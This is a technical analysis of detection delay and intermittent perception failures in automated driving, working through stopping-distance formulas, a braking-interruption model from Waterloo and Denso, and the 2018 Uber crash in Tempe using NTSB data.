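After a pedestrian becomes visible, several things have to happen before the car slows. The times below are invented, and the distances are for a car at 17 mph.

| Stage | What takes time | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to first detection | Waiting for the next frame, processing it, and any missed frames | 0.10 seconds | 0.8 metres |
| First detection to confirmed track | Further detections that the tracker requires | 0.20 seconds | 1.5 metres |
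| Confirmed track to class | Deciding that the object is a pedestrian | 0.05 seconds | 0.4 metres |
| Class to brakes applied | Predicting her path, deciding to brake and building up brake pressure | 0.15 seconds | 1.1 metres |
| Total | | 0.50 seconds | 3.8 metres |

Waymo's phrase "immediately detected" covers only the first row. Some designs assign a class with the first detection, and a car can brake for a confirmed object before classifying it. In either case, the third row adds nothing to the delay.

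Combining sensors can add delay. According to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), cameras typically supply 30 to 60 frames a second but lidar only 10 to 20, so the software may have to hold data from one sensor while it waits for the other. Processing time for 3D detection also varies with how much is in the scene, so a street full of children and queuing cars may take longer to process than an empty one.

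The last stage can fail completely. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examines driving models that perceive a hazard but don't respond to it properly. In one experiment, researchers placed a stationary vehicle in 24 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. The rate of frontal collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes that the model had driven cleanly, 13 ended in a collision after the vehicle was added. A team that measured only detection time would miss this failure.

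### The distance a car needs

The distance at which a pedestrian must become visible is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, t is the total delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is its braking distance.

A car moving at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) travels 7.5 metres during a delay of 0.5 seconds. Emergency braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, takes another 14.1 metres, so the car needs about 21.6 metres to stop. If it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, perhaps because the road is slippery, it needs 45 metres. If a pedestrian becomes visible 30 metres ahead, the car stops about 8 metres short of her with the harder braking but hits her at about 34 km/h with the weaker braking.

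Delay accounts for a larger share of stopping distance at low speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. With emergency braking and the same half-second delay, a car at 17 mph needs 7.4 metres to stop, and the delay accounts for half of that. At 31 metres a second on a highway, the delay accounts for a fifth of the stopping distance.

### A quick reaction or a slower car

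Waymo's defence is that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h) instead of under 6 mph.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that such models start their assessment too late. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he describes Waymo's hypothetical driver as unimpaired, with eyes always on the conflict. The approach measures how well a driver reacts once the child is visible but ignores whether the driver should already have been more careful. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman argued that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called on Waymo to release the video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

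We can use the formula to compare reaction time and speed. Suppose all vehicles brake at 8 metres per second squared. A car that slows from 17 to 6 mph has braked for about 3.2 metres, and it would have needed 3.6 metres to stop, less than half a metre more. The human driver in Waymo's model, who slows only to 14 mph, must have started braking about a quarter of a second later.

Suppose also that Waymo's car took 0.3 seconds to start braking after the girl became visible. That would put her about 5.4 metres ahead when she appeared, and make the modelled human's delay about 0.56 seconds. The next table varies only the speed, holding both delays and the distance fixed.

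| Speed | Car with Waymo's assumed delay | Modelled human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops about 0.6 metres short | Hits her at about 10 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops about 1.6 metres short | Barely stops in time |

At equal speeds, the car does better than the person, as Waymo claims. But a person driving at 13 mph, despite reacting more slowly, avoids the child that the car hits when driving at 17 mph. The car would also have stopped in time from 15 mph, which was the speed limit until 12 metres before the impact. Assuming a half-second delay for the car gives the same pattern.

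These figures are rough because Waymo rounded its speeds and the calculation ignores the girl's movement, even though she was almost past the car when it hit her. They still support Koopman's main point that the choice of speed mattered at least as much as the reaction. They don't show whether the software had slowed the car for the school. The car was well under the 25 mph limit, which could have been caution, but it had just turned a corner and may have been speeding up. Koopman accepts that outsiders don't know whether the car was adapting to its surroundings.

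### Experiments with slow perception

*SPARK* (2026), which describes a detector for racing cars, notes that developers report running times on different hardware and that standard detection benchmarks such as nuScenes do not measure delay. A slow detector can therefore score as well as a fast one on these benchmarks.

*Bend the Clock* (2026) describes streaming perception, a remedy that researchers proposed several years ago. The method scores the latest available output against the scene at the moment of scoring, instead of the scene in the frame that produced the output. If a cyclist is riding at 5 metres a second and the detector takes a tenth of a second, the box is half a metre behind the cyclist when it arrives. A later detector, StreamYOLO, compensated by predicting where objects would be when it finished processing. *Bend the Clock* applies the same idea to event cameras, which record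 changes in brightness instead of complete frames. Prediction helps with a cyclist who is already in view, but would not have helped with a child who appeared in no earlier frame.

*Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many frames a car has to process. The researchers ran NVIDIA's driving software in simulation at rates from 1 to 30 frames a second. When the vehicle ahead left the lane and revealed a stationary obstacle, the minimum safe rate was two frames a second at 20 mph and six at 40 mph. But the available distance mattered more than speed alone. When the car was following 50 metres behind another vehicle at 70 mph, less than one frame a second was enough, even though that vehicle braked to a stop.

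Their model searches for the longest processing time that still lets the car brake safely. It sets the reaction time to

l + K(l − l₀)

where l is the processing time per frame being considered, l₀ is the system's current processing time and K is the number of frames needed to confirm an object. Hsiao and colleagues used K = 5. If the time per frame rises from 33 to 167 milliseconds, the reaction time is 0.83 seconds, so a slowdown of 0.13 seconds per frame costs far more than that by the time the car brakes.

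They concluded that the system needed to process at most 36% of the frames that a 30-frame-a-second design would process. That reduction depends on knowing what is nearby. They left hidden and not-yet-detected objects to future work, and in a scenario with nothing beside the car, the model allowed the side cameras one second per frame. At 17 mph, a car travels 7.6 metres in that time, which is more than the distance between the girl and the car in the calculation above.

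More recently, *SWIFT* (2026) measured the effect on driving by delaying a driving system's commands in the CARLA simulator. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the system had a driving score of 75.6 and succeeded on 52% of routes. The score fell to 50.2 at 500 milliseconds and 11.3 at one second, when the system succeeded on fewer than 1% of routes. The system also made decisions less often as the delay grew, so the results reflect both late information and less frequent decisions.

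Other software can make infrequent perception results less harmful. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), a car that repeated its last command until the next result arrived drove very badly at five results a second. The same network performed well when a fast controller kept adjusting the commands between results.

A test that counts only collisions can miss the effect of a delay. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that delaying information by 40 simulation cycles tripled the odds of an accident, while a 20-cycle delay did not significantly change them. But the 20-cycle delay still reduced the closest distance to another vehicle by almost a metre.

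A delay can postpone the response by more than the delay itself. *LAVQA* (2025) studied cars that share decisions with a human. In its right-turn scenario, a latency of 0.1 seconds delayed recognition of a high collision risk by 0.29 seconds, and a latency of 0.2 seconds delayed it by 0.75 seconds. At 0.3 seconds or more, the system did not recognise the high risk before the collision.

Earlier detection helps only if the planner uses the extra time. Ma and colleagues varied how long an initially hidden cyclist was visible before the potential collision. With longer warnings, one planner's collision rate fell from 59.1% to 5.5%, but a learned planner called LatentDriver did worse, so earlier detection alone would not have made it safe.

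### Turning Late into a requirement

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues at York, 2025) adapts an earlier rule for pedestrian crossings. When the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, the adapted rule requires the detector to identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions, under a stated set of camera conditions. Each set is one row of a table that combines faults such as a scratched lens, dirt and a misplaced camera. The table for faults that arise in use has 108 rows.

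By the formula, a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 32 of the 50 metres to stop. That leaves 18 metres, or about 1.3 seconds, for all the stages of delay. At 70 km/h, the same braking takes 63 metres, so the car would have to brake harder even with no delay.

The framework covers how each camera fault affects the brightness and position of pixels, the frame rate and the number of dropped frames. It excludes faults that affect only the frame rate or dropped frames, because they do not change the content of an image. Excluding them makes sense for a detector that processes each image separately, but it leaves out possible causes of Late.

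Suppose a fault cuts a camera to two frames a second but leaves each frame sharp. The detector makes no errors and finds the pedestrian in every frame, and the tracker confirms her after three detections. If she becomes visible just after a frame, confirmation takes almost 1.5 seconds, longer than the 1.3 seconds available at 50 km/h. If the road is too slippery for harder braking, the car hits her at about 15 km/h. A HAZOP team using this framework would need to apply Late to the camera's frames separately, and set a minimum frame rate or a maximum gap between frames.

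The 50-metre rule would not have covered Santa Monica either. The girl crossed in the middle of the block, and she was not visible from 50 metres away. That situation calls for a limit on speed, which comes from solving the same formula for v:

v = √(a²t² + 2as) − at

Here s is the distance to the nearest place where somebody could emerge into the car's path. For a gap between queuing vehicles 5 metres ahead, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is 5.8 metres per second, or 13 mph. A team could limit this rule to places where children are likely, since a car that followed it beside every parked vehicle would travel very slowly through most towns.

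Ma and colleagues measured a similar trade-off when they trained LatentDriver on examples of safe manoeuvres around hidden hazards. Collisions with the hazard fell by 54.8 percentage points in new Reactive tests, but the car covered 12.7 metres less in eight seconds on roads with the hazard removed.

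## Intermittent: the Waterloo and Denso braking model

Intermittent concerns objects that the detector loses and then finds again. The York worksheets do not specify how long such a gap must last to be dangerous. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada and Denso, a Japanese maker of car parts, published a model for calculating this for a car braking behind a stationary vehicle.

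### Error sequences and hazardous error patterns

One missed frame is rarely dangerous, because a car that fails to brake for a tenth of a second can brake slightly harder afterwards. The model therefore deals with error sequences, which are successions of errors over time, such as a detector missing the vehicle ahead in frames 3, 4 and 9. A hazardous error sequence is one that makes the whole car behave dangerously.

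A hazardous error pattern is a rule that describes a set of these sequences by their timing and size, such as "at least 19 misses in 150 frames". Engineers need patterns because 150 frames allow about 10⁴⁵ combinations of detections and misses, far too many to test one by one.

A team first applies HAZOP guidewords such as No, More and Less to the whole vehicle's braking, which gives results such as "no braking when braking is needed". The team then works back to which tracker outputs would cause that behaviour, and which detector outputs would cause those tracker outputs. The analysis stops at the detector because nobody can calculate which images will make a neural network miss a car. Testers instead have to measure how often the detector produces the outputs that lead to the braking failure.

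### A stationary car 117.5 metres ahead

The automated car is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) when it starts to brake for a stationary car 117.5 metres ahead. The plan is to brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, which takes 112.5 metres and leaves a gap of 5 metres. The software continually recalculates the constant deceleration needed to stop there, and can command up to 8 metres per second squared.

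If the stationary car disappears from the world model, the software treats the road as clear. It stops braking and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared until the automated vehicle is back at 15 metres per second. When the stationary car reappears, the software brakes again, harder than before.

The model gives the shortest total loss of braking that could lead to each level of harm. The levels, S0 to S3, are classes from ISO 26262 and here refer to harm to belted people in the front seats of the automated car.

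| Total time without braking | Highest impact speed | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 seconds | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 seconds | 5.3 metres a second (19 km/h) | S0: no injuries |
| 2.29 to 2.76 seconds | 7.8 metres a second (28 km/h) | S1: light or moderate injuries |
| 2.76 to 3.57 seconds | 10.3 metres a second (37 km/h) | S2: severe injuries, survival probable |
| 3.57 to 7.83 seconds | 15 metres a second (54 km/h) | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |

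The last figure, 7.83 seconds, is the time the car takes to reach the stationary one if it never brakes.

The figure of 3.57 seconds appears to be a mistake. Under the model's equations, a car that loses the object at 6.9 metres a second and accelerates for 3.37 seconds hits it at 10.3 metres a second. The other durations agree with the equations. The error is unsafe because a team relying on the published figure would overestimate how long braking must be lost to cause the most severe injuries.

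The researchers convert seconds to frames by dividing time into steps of 0.1 seconds. An uninterrupted stop takes 15 seconds, or 150 steps, and 1.97 seconds contains 19 whole steps. Fewer than 19 missed frames out of 150 therefore cannot cause a collision in this scenario, regardless of when they occur.

### Why the placing of a gap matters

In one of the model's examples, the car loses its braking twice, for 1.9 seconds and then for 2.1 seconds. After the first interruption, it can still stop in the right place by braking at 2 metres per second squared. After the second, even full braking is not enough, and it hits the stationary car at 6 metres per second. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to the same impact speed as these two, which total 4 seconds.

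The researchers rely on a theorem that one well-placed interruption is always at least as dangerous as several with the same total length. They can therefore calculate the worst single interruption and use its length as a limit on the total. No arrangement of interruptions below this limit causes a collision. The limit is cautious because, although some arrangements above it cause a collision, many do not.

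The next table applies the model's equations to one gap of 2.5 seconds. Only the moment at which it begins changes.

| Speed when the gap begins | Distance to the stationary car | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres a second | 117.5 metres | The car stops as planned, braking at 1.5 metres per second squared |
| 10 metres a second | 55 metres | The car stops as planned, braking at 3.6 metres per second squared |
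| 5 metres a second | 17.5 metres | The car hits the stationary one at about 18 km/h |
| 2 metres a second | 7 metres | The car hits the stationary one at about 15 km/h |

A gap at the start, which a HAZOP team would call Late, is the least harmful here because the car still has plenty of distance in which to brake. The dangerous gaps occur when the car is moving slowly and is close to whatever it is braking for.

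The limit of 1.97 seconds follows from a short calculation. When the car has slowed to v metres a second, it is v²/2 metres from its planned stopping point, and the stationary car is g metres beyond that. During a gap of τ seconds, the car travels vτ + τ²/2 metres and its speed rises to v + τ. It just touches the stationary car if the remaining distance equals its shortest braking distance, (v + τ)²/(2B), where B is the maximum braking. The speed that makes τ smallest gives

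τ = √(g(B − 1)/(B + 1))

With g = 5 and B = 8, the limit is 1.97 seconds, and the worst interruption begins when the car is travelling at about 2.5 metres per second, 8 metres from the stationary car. The limit does not depend on the initial speed. It depends strongly on the planned 5-metre gap, and a car that intended to stop 2 metres behind the other could lose only 1.25 seconds of braking. Halving the maximum braking to 4 metres per second squared has a smaller effect, reducing the limit to 1.73 seconds.

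A detector is probably less likely to miss a stationary car 8 metres away than one 80 metres away. The count of 19 gives every missed frame equal weight, so it is stricter than necessary for a detector whose misses occur mostly at long range.

### How a tracker hides short gaps

So far, each missed frame has interrupted the braking. In practice, a tracker normally keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it in a set number of consecutive frames. During those missed frames, it reports the object's predicted position.

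Suppose the detector processes ten frames a second and a tracker hides the first nine frames of every run of misses. The detector misses the stationary car in 30 of 150 frames.

| Arrangement of the 30 misses | Frames in which the car disappears from the world model | Lost braking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 separate misses | 0 | None |
| Three runs of ten | 3 | 0.3 seconds |
| One run of 30 | 21 | 2.1 seconds |

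Every row exceeds the limit of 18 misses, but only the last could end in a collision. The researchers leave the tracker's help out of the detector's limit because a rule about how misses are arranged would be much harder to state. They argue that a tracker may reduce the number of lost frames but never increases it.

That holds for their simplified tracker, but not for all trackers. Another tracker might drop an object after a single miss and then need three consecutive detections to accept it again. If the detector misses every third frame, 18 misses keep the stationary car out of that tracker's world model for more than five seconds. A team has to check how its tracker readmits a lost object before using the limit.

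Dropping an object can also cause problems after the object returns. In tests for *ADPerf* (2025), which studied slow processing in driving software, the tracker dropped obstacles that it had not received for more than a second. When they returned, they had no position history, so the software predicted their movement badly. It then replanned the route repeatedly, and the car froze.

The drawback of a longer keep-alive rule is that the tracker also holds on to phantoms and to objects that have left. If it keeps a phantom for nine extra frames and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared throughout, the car unnecessarily loses another 16 km/h. *Albireo* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for bridging a gap in dashcam video, which should limit this problem. The object's last real detection must have had high confidence, and the number of consecutive misses must stay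 below a fixed limit.

The tracker's position estimate can also be wrong. The braking model assumes that the tracker reports the exact distance for as long as it maintains the object's track, which is reasonable for a parked car but less so for a person. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) gave several trackers identical detections of pedestrians around a mobile robot. After one second without a detection, the best conventional tracker still had the right person in the right place in 45% of cases. Their own tracker did so in 37% of cases, and the other five in less than 1%.

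Some of those trackers had stopped reporting the person by then, as their settings required. Others recognised the person again when detections resumed, which preserves the history but does not help a car that had to brake during the gap. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados set the keep-alive time separately for each pedestrian, between half a second and two seconds. It was longer for pedestrians whose recent movement the tracker had predicted well. The tracker also stopped reporting a predicted position before two pedestrians were due to come within half a metre of each other, when it could easily confuse them.

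### Assumptions and a test in simulation

The figure of 1.97 seconds is based on the assumptions that the car measures its speed and distance perfectly, that its brakes respond at once, and that the only error is a missing object. The model also has no object classes, so it cannot represent the changes of class that Intermittent covers.

The researchers recommend adding the reaction delay to the length of the interruption. With a delay of half a second, a car in this scenario could lose only about 1.5 seconds of detections. The assumption that the car accelerates during a gap makes the allowable interruption shorter. If the car held its speed instead, the same equations would allow almost three seconds.

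The researchers tested the method with a complete set of driving software in a detailed vehicle simulator. They adjusted the model to the simulated car's braking, acceleration and delays, and it predicted that 16 consecutive missed detections would be safe, including nine that the tracker would hide. They then removed between 23 and 27 consecutive detections at the worst moment and ran each case 100 times.

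| Consecutive misses | Result |
|---|---|
| 23 | No collisions |
| 24 | Collisions in 17% of runs |
| 27 | Collisions in every run |

The model was conservative, as intended, mainly because the simulated car accelerated less during the gap than the model assumed. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, and the researchers estimate that searching random sequences would have needed far more.

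They then set the requirement at the simulated limit, so the detector must only rarely miss the stationary car in 24 or more of 56 frames. This is less conservative than using the model's limit. Zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, so 23 misses are not proven safe in the way that 16 are under the model's assumptions.

The same method can handle errors in magnitude as well as missing objects. If the software consistently applies 14% less braking than it should, the car overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. If the software applies half the braking it should, the car overshoots by less than 2 metres of the 5 available. The software keeps recalculating, so it compensates for weak braking early on by braking harder later. Underestimating the car's speed could cause either error. By the braking formula, the underestimate would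 be about 7% in the first case and 29% in the second.

Lost detections and a wrong speed can also occur together. The researchers treat them as independent and rare, which makes the chance of both small enough to ignore. Their car's speed sensor and object detector are separate, but snow could hide a vehicle from the detector and also make the wheels slip, causing a wrong speed reading. A team would therefore need to check the independence assumption for each type of weather.

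The researchers also applied the approach to merging vehicles, a vehicle ahead that brakes hard, and a junction with a stop sign. Some of these cases needed a different kind of pattern, such as a run of consecutive errors anywhere in the scenario or at its start.

Other scenarios leave much less time. In simulated highway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. A car that already needs to brake hard can't brake much harder to make up for a delay, unlike one braking gently for something more than 100 metres away.

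### From missed frames to the chance of a collision

The approach grew out of *The missing link*, an earlier paper from the same two organisations. It uses the term misperception pattern for a rule that describes drives by the perception errors they contain. A hazardous misperception pattern combines such a rule with a driving scenario in which those errors could cause a crash.

Its worked example is also a car approaching a stationary one, at 40 km/h. An interruption of 0.48 seconds can cause a collision. That is a quarter of the later figure, largely because the car's maximum braking was 2.86 metres per second squared and it was already using 2.01. At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. The tracker compensates for the first nine misses, so for a collision the detector must miss the stationary car at least 14 times in an approach of up to 55 frames. *Explaining Unreliable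 Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reused this rule in a safety argument for software that learns the conditions in which a detector is reliable.

*The missing link* then estimates the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames. In ordinary scenes, the lidar detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames. Allowing for sampling error raises the estimated miss rate to 6.7%. At that rate, if frames are independent, the chance is about one in 87,000.

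Crowded scenes came out much worse, at about one in 490, although the detector missed a smaller share of vehicles in them, 4.5%. Only 67 frames were crowded, so the allowance for sampling error was large and raised the estimated miss rate to 11%. As a result, crowded scenes account for most of the estimated risk. Collecting more crowded frames would probably lower the risk estimate without any change to the detector.

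The independence of misses matters more than sample size. *The missing link* acknowledges that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stationary car in 1,000 had a shape that the detector never recognised, the share of missed frames would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the chance of 14 misses would rise to at least one in 1,000, almost 90 times the calculated figure. In the extreme case, where every miss came from a car that the detector never recognised, a miss rate of 6.7% would make one approach in 15 hazardous.

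Misses are likely to cluster. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detection depends mostly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, such as an odd shape or a dark background. It models each object as switching between detectable and undetectable states, with the next state depending on the current one. If a missed object has a 90% chance of being missed again in the next frame, a quarter of runs of misses last at least 14 frames. If misses were independent, with a 5% chance in each frame, runs that long would almost never occur.

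### How often detections flicker

Flicker often begins when an object's confidence falls below the confidence threshold. *COVTrack++* (2026) describes this happening between consecutive frames that look almost the same.

Recent studies mostly measure flicker indirectly, by how much a detector improves when software fills short gaps in its detections. Taherin and colleagues call flicker a frequent source of missed objects in their 200 dashcam clips. Filling short gaps raised average precision from 57.2–57.8% to 61.7%. In videos of drones, *Drone Detection and Tracking with YOLO and a Rule-based Method* (2025) usually recovered between 2% and 10% more detections by bridging sudden drops in confidence. Both results suggest that short gaps are common, but neither is a rate of flicker, and detecting small flying drones is a poor guide to detecting cars.

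Labels can also flicker. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tested software that labels every pixel in drone footage. Between 16% and 29% of pixels changed label from one sampled frame to the next, depending on the software. Some of these changes came from the camera's movement. Correcting for it reduced one program's average across scenes from 30% to 26%. A detector that gives each object a single class may be steadier, because errors in a few pixels need not change that class.

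Some misses last far longer than any tracker could bridge. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) examined three detection systems on recorded drives. One, which combined lidar and cameras, had no matching detection for a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. Another system reported a phantom object for 19 seconds. Such long misses support the view that misses cluster, but the study counts an object as missed if its reported centre is more than 2 metres off, so some of the "missed" vehicles may have been reported at the wrong position.

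Long misses are not always dangerous. During the 16-second miss, the car never needed to brake harder than 2.4 metres per second squared, because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. Kaul and colleagues found that between 70% and 84% of missed objects would have required braking of less than 2 metres per second squared. But a person was driving when the data was recorded, so the study shows how much braking was needed, not what an automated car would have done if it had missed the vehicle.

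*Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard accuracy scores do not measure stability. Its Stability Index scores how much an object's confidence, position, size and heading vary over time. The index is useful for comparing detectors, but a braking analysis also needs the lengths of the gaps in detection. None of these studies reports the distribution of gap lengths in ordinary traffic.

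Testers could use labelled video to count the misses in each approach to a stationary car and record the longest run of them. The video needs frequent labels, though. The nuScenes dataset has labels only twice a second, so a gap of 0.48 seconds could fall between two labelled frames and go unrecorded. In *The missing link*, a gap of that length is long enough for a collision if it interrupts the braking.

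## Late and Intermittent together: the Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

The Waterloo and Denso model counts missed detections but has no object classes. In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the car tracked the victim until impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running experimental driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. Molloy and McDermid describe the crash as both Late and Intermittent, which can be checked against the data from the seconds before impact in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

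### The last six seconds

The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes, travelling just under the 45 mph limit. Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left towards the right-hand kerb. In the table, "other" is the software's class for an unknown object, and "static" means the software predicted the object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
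|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
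| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new class | The operator takes the wheel |

Radar detected Herzberg first, when she was about 107 metres away, and the later classes came from lidar. Her first class was "vehicle" in both NTSB's final report and the table in its *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, although the text of the supporting document gives it as "other". The car began to slow because it was approaching a planned right turn, not because of Herzberg.

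### How a change of class erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path in four steps:

1. It tracked the object, calculated its speed and heading, and assigned it a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other.
2. It usually assigned a goal based on the class and location. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal.
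3. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path.
4. If the class changed, it stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new.

A single position gives no velocity, so after most changes of class the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. It did this 4.2 seconds before impact, for example, when it changed her class to "vehicle". By 3.9 seconds it had some positions to work with again, but it now predicted that the supposed vehicle would drive along the left lane. The class then began to alternate, and the software alternated between these two wrong predictions, neither of which put her in front of the car.

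Losing the history only partly explains the wrong path. Herzberg crossed between 9 and 10 metres of road from first detection to impact, so she was walking at about 1.7 metres a second. Between 2.6 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the system kept classifying her as a bicycle while she walked nearly 2 metres towards the car's lane. The table still shows a bicycle travelling along the left lane throughout that period. Apparently, a second of sideways movement did not outweigh the goal the system assigned to her as a bicycle.

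The software also had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian. The software could recognise pedestrians, so it makes more sense to treat the wrong class and the missing goal as separate problems, as the NTSB does in its later analysis. An earlier NTSB passage gives the missing goal as a reason why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

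### The braking delay

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software again treated her as static and planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

The situation now met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. This also gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added the delay because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently.

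After the one-second delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact. In Tempe, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the delay.

The next table estimates what other braking rules could have achieved from the same moment, if the brakes had responded without any further delay.

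| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Result |
|---|---|
| Uber's actual rules | The car hits her at 39 mph |
| No suppression, but the same limits on braking | The car hits her at about 31 mph |
| No suppression, and braking builds up four times as fast | The car hits her at about 22 mph |
| The hardest braking the road allowed, about 9 metres per second squared, at once | The car stops between 1 and 2 metres short |

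Removing the one-second delay would therefore have helped only modestly while the limit on how fast braking could build up remained.

### The safety operator

Uber relied on a safety operator to handle emergencies that the software could not. The operator was supposed to watch the road with hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. The software gave no alert when the one-second delay began, so the operator had to notice the danger unaided.

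The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and Uber had made the task harder by removing the second operator from its cars about five months earlier. In 2019, prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*

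An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It calculated this by taking the time before impact and subtracting the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop. That subtracts too much, because a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would have covered in the same time at constant speed. Full braking about 1.1 seconds before impact could still have stopped the car in time, so the operator had about a second longer to respond than the NTSB estimated.

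### What was late?

Molloy and McDermid call the crash Late on the incorrect grounds that the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB report they cite, the software never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds it changed her class from "other" to "bicycle" and recognised that a collision was imminent.

Ryan et al. say the classifier failed to categorise her consistently as a pedestrian with a bicycle, which also understates the error. The York paper makes a smaller mistake in placing one of the predicted paths along the left-turn lanes, when that path ran along the through lane next to the car.

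Different outputs of the software call for different guidewords:

| Output | What happened | Guideword |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of an object | 5.6 seconds before impact | None, because it was in time |
| Class | Never "pedestrian" | Other than |
| Class over time | Changed at least seven times in 4.4 seconds | Intermittent |
| Predicted path | Never across the road | Other than |
| Recognition of an imminent collision | 1.2 seconds before impact | Late |
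| Emergency braking | Never happened | No |

Late therefore applies to the software's recognition of the collision, not to its detection or classification of Herzberg. The software based even that recognition on her position, because it never predicted that she would walk across the road.

Under Uber's limits on braking, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment, the world model contained a bicycle travelling along the next lane. The system recognised the hazard 1.2 seconds before impact, about a second too late for a full stop.

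Volvo's own emergency braking system could have braked later and still helped, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with ideal sensors and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 of the 20 simulations, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

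Intermittent is the better of the two York labels because it covers changes of class. Molloy and McDermid also note that the software discarded Herzberg's tracking history each time her class changed. This supports their view that analysts need to know the system's design, despite the error about her class.

### The same flicker in a different design

If the tracker had kept Herzberg's positions whenever her class changed, the software could have projected her path into the car's lane 4.2 seconds before impact. By then the lidar had detected her for one second, during which she walked about 1.7 metres. At that speed, she would walk another 7 metres across the road before the car arrived, which would put her in its lane. The car was about 81 metres away and could have stopped by braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared.

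The class could then have kept changing without causing a collision, but only if the software had given her movement more weight than the goal it assigned to a vehicle or bicycle. Uber's software might not have done so, given what it predicted during the one second when her class was stable.

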